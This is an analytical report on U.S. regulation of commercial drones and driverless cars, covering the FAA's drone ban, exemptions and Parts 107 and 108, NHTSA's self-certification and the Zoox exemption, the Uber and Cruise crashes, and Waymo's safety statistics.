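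Other rules would have hindered commercial drone flights even if a certificate had existed. Since 1968 pilots have had to watch for other aircraft "so as to see and avoid" them, and the FAA read this as requiring the view from inside the aircraft, which a remote pilot never has. A commercial pilot's certificate required 250 hours of flight time, and pilots training in a crewed aircraft learned very little about losing the radio link to a drone.

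The ban depended on whether a flight was commercial, not on how dangerous it was. A hobbyist could fly a drone over a field, but an estate agent who made the same flight for work broke the FAA's policy. The distinction had some basis, since businesses may fly more often and nearer to people than hobbyists do, but it was a poor substitute for rules about weight, height and distance. The FAA promised in the notice to study a separate category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight, but a rule for them took another nine years.

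### The Pirker case

In practice, the FAA enforced the ban loosely. It knew that some companies were flying under the hobbyists' guidelines, and it imposed its first fine for reckless drone flying only in 2013. The pilot, Raphael Pirker, was a Swiss national whom a company had paid to film the University of Virginia campus in October 2011. His flying wing weighed about four and a half pounds and cost $130. The FAA alleged that he flew it straight at a person on a pavement, through a tunnel with moving traffic and within about 100 feet of an active heliport. It sought $10,000 under the general rule against careless or reckless operation of an aircraft.

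Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties. In March 2014 an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, dismissed the case, *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), without considering whether the flight had been dangerous. Geraghty held that a model aircraft was not an "aircraft" under the regulations, since the FAA had for decades asked modellers only for voluntary compliance. He observed that the FAA's reading would extend the regulations to paper planes. He also found that the 2007 notice could not support the penalty. It did not bind the public if it was a statement of policy, and it was not valid as a rule because the FAA had not followed the rulemaking procedure, which starts with publishing a proposal.

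In November the NTSB's full board reversed the decision. The statute defines an aircraft as any contrivance used to fly in the air, and the board found no exception for models or for machines without a pilot on board. It sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly. Pirker settled before any hearing took place, paying $1,100 in January 2015 and admitting no violation, according to AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015).

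The board did not decide whether the 2007 notice was binding. That question mattered much less once the board ruled that a drone is an aircraft, because the certificate requirements for aircraft come from the statute itself. The FAA could not waive a statutory requirement on its own, so any lawful exception to the ban depended on Congress.

### Exemptions under section 333

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which President Obama signed on 14 February 2012, had already required the agency to integrate drones safely into American airspace by 30 September 2015 (Werfelman, *Joining In*, 2012). Under section 333 of the Act, the Secretary of Transportation could let some drones fly sooner and without an airworthiness certificate. The Secretary first had to find that they would not endanger other aircraft, the public or national security, considering their size, weight and speed, how close they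 would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether the operator could see them.

The FAA took more than two and a half years to grant the first exemptions. Seven film production companies applied on 27 May 2014, and six received permission on 25 September to film on closed sets. *FAA to Allow Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles for Film Industry* (2014), by Cooley, the law firm that represented the companies, describes these as the first approvals for commercial drone flights in the continental United States. The six companies had to report any accident or incident to the FAA. The agency had about 40 petitions on file.

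The number of exemptions then grew quickly. Researchers at Bard College counted 178 in April 2015, more than three times as many as in the previous five months combined. The total passed 500 at the start of June and 1,000 later that summer. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* eventually listed 5,541. But petitions arrived even faster, and more than 7,000 petitioners were still waiting when the general rule came out in June 2016, according to Bell's *A New Regime* (2016).

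Section 333 also did not change the pilot requirements, so a company with an exemption still had to find someone with a certificate earned in crewed aircraft. In *Section 333*, the FAA described the exemptions as a bridge to the coming rule and expected them to give law-abiding operators "a competitive advantage" that would discourage illegal flights. That advantage lasted only while competitors waited for their own exemptions, so companies that already had one had little reason to want faster approvals.

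### Part 107 and the end of the general ban

Since the general rule, Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016, businesses have not needed individual permission for ordinary flights. The operator must pass a written test, and the FAA estimated the total cost of qualifying at about $150. The drone needs no airworthiness certificate, but it must weigh less than 55 pounds, stay within the operator's sight and normally fly no higher than 400 feet. The original version of the rule also limited flights to daylight and twilight and kept drones away from bystanders.

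The FAA had no reliability standard for small drones when it wrote these limits. Rather than create one, it limited the damage an unreliable drone could do. A light drone flown away from bystanders will seldom hurt anyone when it fails, and an operator who can see it can usually steer it clear of a helicopter. Regulators can sometimes make up for a missing standard by making a product's failures tolerable, but only if they know what harm a failure would do.

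| From | Paid flights allowed without individual permission | Paid flights allowed with individual permission |
|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | None | None in practice |
| September 2014 | None | Flights within sight, by exemption |
| August 2016 | Daytime flights within sight and away from bystanders | Flights at night, over people or beyond sight, by waiver |
| 2021 | Also night flights and some flights over people | Flights beyond sight and the remaining flights over people |

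The FAA answered critics on both sides in the preamble to its 2016 rule, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. An airline pilots' coalition objected to lowering safety standards "in the name of expedience", while Amazon and several farm bureaus objected to postponing riskier flights, such as those beyond the operator's sight. The FAA replied that it would waste the benefits of the safest flights if it held them back until it had solved the problems of the riskiest. It also expected data from the safest flights to help it write rules for the others.

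The FAA created waivers for flights outside the limits. An applicant must show that the proposed flight "can safely be conducted", but Part 107 does not define what evidence is sufficient. One company, NetMoby, urged the FAA to set specific standards at the outset so that waiver requests would not overwhelm the agency. The FAA declined because detailed requirements might exclude safety measures not yet invented. Both arguments had merit, but the decision left waivers without specific standards, even though the rule was meant to fill a gap in standards.

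### Beyond the operator's sight

Many of the most valuable uses of drones, such as delivering parcels and inspecting long pipelines, require flying beyond the operator's sight. Someone or something else must then watch for other aircraft.

Drones detect other aircraft mainly through ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its position, height and speed about once a second. A drone with a receiver can detect a broadcasting aircraft from miles away. But gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to broadcast at low altitude, and some military and police aircraft are allowed to switch their transmitters off. Drones are generally barred from transmitting because so many of them could saturate the frequencies. Cameras can detect silent aircraft but sometimes mistake birds for them, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar covers only a small area. *Transforming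 Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, finds that most waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight rely on ADS-B. But transportation officials told the auditors that ADS-B alone was not reliable enough.

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers. Officials told GAO that the process consumed a lot of resources because, without standards for the technology, they had to assess every application separately. The waivers do not cover carrying other people's goods for pay. Delivery companies need an air carrier certificate, which the FAA designed for small airlines, and exemptions from the parts that make no sense for a drone. Wing, a sister company of Google, obtained the first such certificate for drones in April 2019.

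The FAA has also run a series of pilot programmes. Six test sites were operating by the end of 2015, and an Integration Pilot Program ran from 2017 to 2020, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Its successor, BEYOND, finished its first phase in 2025. The FAA announced a second phase on 27 August 2026 with up to eight new participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026). It will cover flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, and Daleo (2026), in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, notes that the first phase had identified more challenges. GAO had warned in 2008 that dealing with the obstacles to routine drone flights could take a decade or longer, and the FAA was still recruiting participants for pilot programmes 18 years later.

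### The proposed Part 108

The FAA started work on a general rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight in 2021. An advisory committee reported in March 2022, and in May 2024 Congress gave the agency four months to publish a proposal. The FAA published it almost eleven months late, on 7 August 2025. Under the proposed Part 108, an operator would still need the FAA's approval, but could get it by meeting published requirements instead of arguing its own case. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met technical standards that industry bodies write and the FAA accepts.

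The proposal drew about 3,100 comments, more than half of them about right-of-way. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, many crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would instead have to give way to drones that do. Crewed aircraft would keep their priority near airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas.

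This would shift part of the burden of safety from the newcomer to people who were already flying. An association of hang-glider and paraglider pilots told the FAA in 2022 that its members could not give way to drones, which are hard to see and can be much faster and more agile than they are. The FAA's answer is to let any pilot keep priority by carrying a cheap portable transmitter. But it has not settled the requirements for one, and GAO reports that no manufacturer had ever produced an earlier type of low-cost beacon for which the FAA did write a standard. The drone companies also have a reasonable argument that one glider pilot without a transmitter could block automated flight across a whole region and lose nothing by it. A cheap transmitter that works would settle most of the dispute, so it would make sense to have one on sale before the priority changes.

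In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on right-of-way and electronic visibility. It missed a presidential deadline of 1 February for the final Part 108 rule. It sent the rule to the White House office for regulatory review on 10 July, according to Harrison's report for a helicopter industry association, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026). The rule was still under review four days before its statutory deadline of 7 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line* do not expect the rule by itself to bring drone operations to commercial scale.

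### What the delay cost and what it prevented

The FAA estimated in 2016 that Part 107 would produce a net benefit of $733 million to $9.0 billion over five years, or roughly $150 million to $1.8 billion a year. The range is wide because the agency used two independent forecasts of how many drones people would buy. Industry estimates were much higher. The FAA quoted one of $82 billion and 100,000 jobs over ten years, which JD Supra (2016) repeats. In 2013 the industry's trade association put the loss from each year of delay at more than $10 billion.

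The industry figures measure total economic activity, including money that customers would otherwise have spent on something else. The FAA tried to measure how much better off customers would be after paying, which is a better guide to what a delay costs. Cheap camera drones that almost anyone could fly appeared only around 2013, so the ban probably cost little in its first years. At the FAA's rate, three years of delay would have cost between $0.4 billion and $5.4 billion, probably towards the lower end because the market was still young. None of these figures include flights beyond the operator's sight, from which Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects gains in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics.

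The ban also made some inspections more dangerous than they needed to be. A drone can inspect a tower or bridge that would otherwise need a climber or a helicopter, and the FAA expected Part 107 to prevent deaths this way. Nobody knows how many deaths drones could have prevented while the ban lasted.

NTSB officials told GAO that they had investigated 37 drone incidents in the United States between 2006 and October 2024, five of which were collisions with crewed aircraft. That is a small number given that the FAA expected the country to have more than a million commercial drones and nearly two million recreational ones by 2025. But the NTSB does not investigate every incident, and nobody has good figures for how many hours drones fly.

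Data on near misses are worse. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but a pilot passing at speed may mistake a bird or a balloon for a drone. Part 107 requires operators to report only serious injuries and property damage of at least $500. An operator whose drone misses a helicopter by ten feet therefore need not report it, although a regulator writing a right-of-way rule would most want to know about such events.

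Hobbyists provide a rough comparison, because they flew the same machines throughout the ban without anyone's approval. In two of the best-known collisions, a recreational drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near New York in September 2017, and another tore a hole in the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires in January 2025. Both operators had let the drone fly out of sight. Two cases cannot prove much, but they support the restriction on flights beyond sight and give no reason to treat paid flights as more dangerous than unpaid ones. The limit on distance is therefore much easier to defend than the 2007 ban, which probably improved safety very little for the burden it imposed.

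### Whether the exemptions produced data or only a queue

The FAA justified its step-by-step approach partly by what it would learn, but there is little sign that it learned much from the section 333 exemptions. It had granted only a few dozen of them, by Bard College's figures, when it proposed Part 107 in February 2015. The final rule largely follows the conditions in those exemptions, as JD Supra points out, but the FAA was drafting both at the same time, so the similarity does not show that it applied lessons from the exemptions to the rule.

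Ski resorts, electricity companies and others had asked for easier terms because of where and how they fly. In the preamble to the final rule, the FAA replied that it did not have enough data to know what precautions operators in a given industry took, or even whether all ski areas were remote. By then it had issued thousands of exemptions, many to companies in those industries. In December 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had streamlined its approvals but had no risk-based system for overseeing operators and no robust way to track what they did. The exemptions had some value because they let several thousand businesses start work sooner, but the FAA mostly wasted the chance to learn about safety from them.

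The FAA did better with night flights. By the time it proposed allowing them generally in 2019, it had granted more than a thousand night waivers and received no reports of accidents under them. FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) turned the usual waiver terms, including training and a flashing light visible for three miles, into general conditions. The same rule also allowed some flights over people, but the evidence for those came mainly from research on injuries. For one category of drone, the maker must show that an impact would injure a person no more severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy. This is a true safety standard that a laboratory can check without knowing how often the drone fails.

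The record is mixed for flights beyond the operator's sight. Near Dallas, several companies have been making deliveries in shared airspace while exchanging flight plans through a common traffic system. GAO reports that the FAA used the results in its Part 108 proposal, where it concluded that companies could largely run such a system themselves if they followed a common technical standard. The FAA therefore learned from conditional entry, but the lessons concerned how drones avoid one another, while the dispute over Part 108 is mostly about how they avoid crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

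The thousand-odd waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight have been less useful on that question. Night waivers had nearly the same terms for everyone, so the FAA could treat them as one large trial. The beyond-sight waivers cover different drones, sensors and places, so a good record under one is little evidence about the next. In 2018 the inspector general found that the FAA had trouble getting enough information from waiver applicants and explaining its refusals to them. GAO concluded in 2023 that the agency still lacked a complete strategy for integrating drones.

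Working through the queue of waiver requests also took resources away from the standards work that could have ended it. GAO reports that the FAA had not begun to develop standards for how drones communicate with and avoid other aircraft. Officials blamed limited resources, which they had put into Part 108 and approving waivers. A regulator that grants case-by-case approvals while standards are missing can therefore prolong the gap, unless it reserves some resources for writing them. The Part 108 proposal includes broader reporting duties so that the FAA can monitor safety, which would have been more useful ten years earlier.

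### Rwanda's earlier start

In October 2016, less than two months after Part 107 took effect, Rwanda let an American company, Zipline, begin delivering blood to hospitals with drones that flew far beyond their operators' sight. Zipline did not receive its U.S. air carrier certificate until 2022.

In a 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Nisingizwe and colleagues examined nearly 13,000 of the Rwandan orders. Drone deliveries took 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road, and after a year hospitals were throwing away about two-thirds less expired blood. If Rwanda had refused drone deliveries in 2016, nobody would have measured these benefits.

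Rwanda admitted one drone operator, Zipline, for one purpose, and Zipline coordinated its flights with air traffic control. The government was Zipline's customer as well as its regulator. Rwanda also has far fewer low-flying aircraft than the United States, so thousands of safe flights there are little evidence of how safely drones would fly among crop dusters in Texas. Rwanda could accept a cruder way of avoiding collisions because they were less likely, and the benefits were unusually large because the drones carried blood that would otherwise have traveled on slow roads. Parts of rural America have similarly empty skies, and uniform conditions for medical deliveries there might have given the FAA the comparable data that its individually negotiated waivers did not.

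## Driverless cars in the United States: software permitted, missing steering wheels forbidden

Federal law lets an American company put driving software into an ordinary car and operate it with nobody in the driver's seat. If the company also removes the steering wheel, it needs an exemption. Both results come from a statute that Congress passed in 1966, when every car had a human driver.

### How one statute produces both defaults

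Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, manufacturers can sell a new car without prior government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, which is called self-certification. NHTSA tests some vehicles afterwards and can order a recall if any vehicle breaks a standard or has a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. European authorities, by contrast, approve each type of car before anyone may sell it.

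No federal standard covers how well a car drives, so manufacturers have nothing to certify on that point. States tested and licensed human drivers. Driving software therefore fell outside both federal vehicle standards and state licensing. Tesla can send new driver-assistance software to cars its customers already own without first asking NHTSA, the federal agency that regulates vehicles.

A car with no human controls cannot meet some of the older standards. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that software could count as the driver under some standards, but because software has no foot, Google's planned car could not meet the brake standard, which called for a "foot control".

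The two defaults match the risks poorly. Bad driving software can kill people, while a missing mirror matters little in a car that uses cameras and lasers to detect its surroundings. A steering wheel has some safety value in a driverless car, because a police officer or firefighter can use it to move a car that has stopped in the wrong place. But regulators did not consider that benefit when they wrote the standards, and it would hardly justify stricter rules for the wheel than for the software.

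### Part 555 and the car without a steering wheel

NHTSA grants exemptions from its standards under its Part 555 regulations. A manufacturer can apply if compliance would cause it serious economic hardship, if the exemption would help it develop a new safety feature, if the exemption would help it develop a low-emission vehicle, or if the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, an exemption on any of the last three grounds covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA must publish the application, invite public comments and explain its decision.

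The exemption process has often been slow. General Motors applied in January 2018 for an exemption for a car without a steering wheel and withdrew the application in 2020, before NHTSA had made a decision. It applied again in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle designed for its driverless-car subsidiary Cruise, and dropped the vehicle in 2024, again before NHTSA had decided. In 2020 NHTSA did exempt a small delivery vehicle made by Nuro, which carried no people and could not exceed 25 miles an hour.

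Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, first tried to do without an exemption. Its vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals, yet in 2022 Zoox certified that it met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an investigation that year, Just Auto reports. In a letter to the agency, Zoox defended its certification as a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, while acknowledging that NHTSA thought they required hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors. The investigation ended only in August 2025, when NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the standards. Self-certification weakened even the strict default, since Zoox could put its vehicles on public roads on its own certificate while NHTSA investigated whether it was valid.

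A demonstration exemption does not allow paid rides. Zoox applied separately for permission to operate commercially, and NHTSA granted it at the end of July 2026, less than five months after inviting comments. NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, rear visibility, brakes and crash protection, until 31 July 2028. It was the first such exemption for a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) lists the main conditions:

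- Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years but may not sell any to the public.
- It must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road.
- Its remote operators must be in the United States.
- It must publish maps of where the vehicles operate.

NHTSA can revoke the exemption if it sees major safety problems. It can also change the conditions without restarting the exemption process, because the exemption requires Zoox to follow a separate "operational authorization" that the agency can revise as the software changes. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency had rarely attached conditions to earlier exemptions, and that when it did, they stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle. Fixed conditions are better suited to hardware such as an unusual bumper than to driving software, which may soon be used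 in another city.

To get the exemption, Zoox had to show that its vehicle was as safe overall as one that met the waived standards. No standard covers driving, so the comparison is mostly about what replaces the mirrors, wipers and pedals. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, was satisfied on those points but told Reuters that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately". Because the vehicle had no steering wheel, NHTSA could impose conditions on its software. The agency has no equivalent control over Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs a much larger fleet of modified conventional cars.

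If Zoox applies for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides. The agency's inaction, which blocked General Motors in 2018, could therefore allow Zoox to keep operating after July 2028.

Keeping cars without steering wheels off the road probably led to few additional deaths, because developers could install the same software in ordinary cars. The restriction mainly hurt companies that had designed a vehicle around its passengers and people who would have found such a vehicle easier to use.

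### California asks for permits, Arizona opened its roads

States can still decide who may drive on their roads. California has required permits for testing autonomous cars since 2014. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a human supervisor, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. To charge passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Zoox's federal exemption did not remove these requirements, and Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was still working with regulators in California and Nevada on paid rides.

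Unlike California, Arizona didn't require companies to get a special permit to test self-driving cars. In 2015 its governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support the testing. In December 2016, Uber started using self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without California's $150 permit, and the state revoked the cars' registrations within a week. Uber then took them by lorry to Arizona, where Ducey publicly welcomed them.

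California had no test of driving competence either, so its permits did not make up for the missing safety standard. But officials received regular information from permit holders and could suspend a permit quickly. The permit requirement also drove a developer that was unwilling to accept supervision to Arizona, which made Californians safer but put people in Arizona at greater risk.

### The Uber death in 2018

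On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also could not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

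The software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that the car was about to crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

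The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. That division of blame is debatable, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works and Uber had removed nearly every other safeguard.

Uber immediately stopped its tests in every city. Ducey suspended Uber's permission to test in Arizona eight days after the crash. Less than a month earlier, he had signed an order letting cars operate there with nobody inside. No federal agency ordered a halt. Uber resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh that December and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

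Few rules followed Herzberg's death. Developers could choose whether to submit safety assessments to NHTSA. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them, but NHTSA did not adopt the requirement. Its first binding response to the lack of information was a 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes, issued more than three years after Herzberg died.

### The Cruise crash in 2023

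Cruise had gone through California's permit stages, and in August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Later that month, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and, as designed, tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. The Cruise car's first impact may have been hard to avoid, but moving again was a basic failure, because a car should not drive on after a collision without first locating the person.

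Cruise's dealings with regulators made matters worse. State officials said Cruise did not show them the footage of the dragging when they met the next day, and that they received the full video ten days later. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording, but lawyers it hired found later that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that employees had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

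The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. It later paid NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) says the two "infamous crashes" were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

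California officials stopped Cruise quickly once they had the evidence, but they lacked it for most of the delay. A company that controls the cameras can delay its removal from the road by not being candid with officials. Arizona acted faster in 2018, partly because police had the car and released video of Herzberg's death within days.

California later passed a law that lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket. Texas had let driverless cars operate without a permit since 2017, but in 2025 it decided to require state authorisation for commercial ones. Permissive states have moved some way towards California's approach, while the federal default for driving software has not changed.

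### What federal crash reports can show

NHTSA's crash-reporting order, first issued in June 2021, covers fully automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human watches. Before then, the agency heard about crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to tell it. NHTSA designed the order to find defects. Between mid-2025 and July 2026, the reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, according to NHTSA.

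The agency received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance between June and December 2025. These figures do not show which technology is more dangerous, because companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles travel. A company with 100 crashes over 100 million miles has a much lower crash rate than one with 20 crashes over a million miles, despite its higher total.

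The reports also include crashes that a human driver would not have reported. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, read the reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024 one by one. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and then excluded about a quarter of those, such as incidents in which the car ran over debris or a human was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. In 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for minor damage and dropped duplicate reports, so newer figures are easier to compare with crashes by human drivers but harder to compare with older reports.

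*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a paper from October 2026, compares the mix of crash types because mileage data are missing. This lets it include every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do, because doubling a company's crashes of every kind would leave its mix unchanged.

Some dangerous behaviour does not appear in crash reports, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine for five minutes without touching anything. San Francisco's fire department had logged dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way by the time Cruise won its expanded permit in August 2023. NHTSA's strongest warning came almost three years later, in July 2026, when Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers and told them to fix it at once. Zoox then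 recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because the software might not detect heavy smoke. General use had produced the evidence early, but it went to a city fire department that had no power over the permits.

### Whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crashes with police records for similar vehicles, roads and places, across 11 crash types. Crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction relative to human drivers. Those with a reported injury were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Injury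 crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and no crash type was significantly more common.

The research comes from Waymo itself, so independent checks matter. The IIHS study covers about 50 million driverless miles, many of them also included in Waymo's research, and finds 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the results down by city, with reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but an increase of 4 percent in Austin, where the sample was small.

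Waymo has since extended its own figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. It reports the following rates for crashes that injured anyone.

| | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
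| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate hardly varies between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on how researchers choose the benchmark. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. The IIHS researchers used the whole urbanised area, including quieter suburbs. That probably explains part of the gap between the two results for San Francisco, although the two studies also counted different kinds of crash. Waymo's adjustment seems fairer in principle, but it relies on more modelling. Even the less favourable comparison shows a large improvement overall.

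Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, and they are only 48 percent less frequent than the human benchmark. The IIHS study suggests why. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40 percent less often. Better software can do less to prevent crashes caused by other drivers, though a car that brakes unexpectedly may share the responsibility.

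The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but it does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. The figures also exclude freeways, come from cities with little snow, and cover only Waymo. IIHS points out that nobody can know how often other companies' cars crash without their mileage. Federal rules still permit those companies' software by default, on the same terms as Waymo's.

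### How many miles would prove it, and whether to wait

Before any of this evidence existed, two studies by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, shaped the argument about when to let driverless cars in. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet is exactly that dangerous, the chance of its driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), where r is the death rate per mile. To reject that possibility with 95 percent confidence, the chance must fall to 5 percent, which gives

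n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and one death would spoil the result. Proving a modest improvement in safety takes much longer.

| Outcome measured | Miles with no such event, to show the cars are no worse than people | Miles to show that cars 20 percent safer really are safer |
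|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before public use, and that developers and regulators would need other methods, such as simulation, and rules that could adapt. That conclusion still holds for deaths. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but since the start of 2025 at least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo and were started by other road users. The same test requires about 580 million miles if there are two deaths instead of none. Safety has turned out to be easier to establish for injuries than it looked in 2016, because a large improvement can be detected in far fewer miles than a 20 percent one.

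Kalra and David Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, asked what waiting would cost. They compared letting driverless cars in when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In simplified form, their model calculates each year's deaths as

deaths = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

where M is the total number of miles driven, s is the share driven by automated cars, h is the human death rate per mile and a is the automated cars' rate. Early entry increases s sooner. It can also reduce a sooner if developers learn from the extra driving. Across 500 scenarios, early entry saved more lives over the long run in every case, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and nearly always did so in the short run as well.

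Much of that result follows from assuming that the cars are already safer than people. If they are, each mile they take over saves lives at once, and waiting has little benefit. But by the 2016 calculation, confirming that they are 10 percent safer would take billions of miles if deaths were the measure. Uber's cars had driven only two or three million miles when one killed Elaine Herzberg. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a 2 to 3 percent chance of causing any death over that distance. One crash is weak evidence, but it gives reason to doubt that Uber's cars met even the lower threshold, despite having human supervisors.

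The model also leaves out what happened to Cruise. One badly handled crash can close a company and make the public less willing to ride with its competitors, which lowers s for years. Early entry then saves lives only if someone removes the worst performers before they discredit the others. That requires mileage and incident data that are still not collected under federal law.

### The first driving standards

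NHTSA began work on performance standards for driving systems in March 2026. The agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a consortium, announced four months later, to gather data and speed up the work with $5 million over three years. By comparison, General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, but a three-year programme that starts in the second half of 2026 will still be running then.

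Writing a safety standard for driving software is also difficult because the 1966 statute requires standards to be "objective", so that a manufacturer can tell from a test whether its vehicle complies. This works for brakes because an engineer can measure the stopping distance. But developers can train software to pass a short published list of traffic situations, and passing would reveal little about how it handles smoke, floods or a person under the car. If NHTSA keeps the situations secret or varies them, a manufacturer can't be sure in advance that its car will pass.

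A safety case avoids this problem because the developer argues from all its evidence that the system is safe enough. In June 2026 the United States joined China, Japan and European countries in voting for a global regulation on automated driving that requires a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after the cars enter the market. Someone still has to judge whether the developer's argument is good, but under self-certification no official does so before the car goes on the road.

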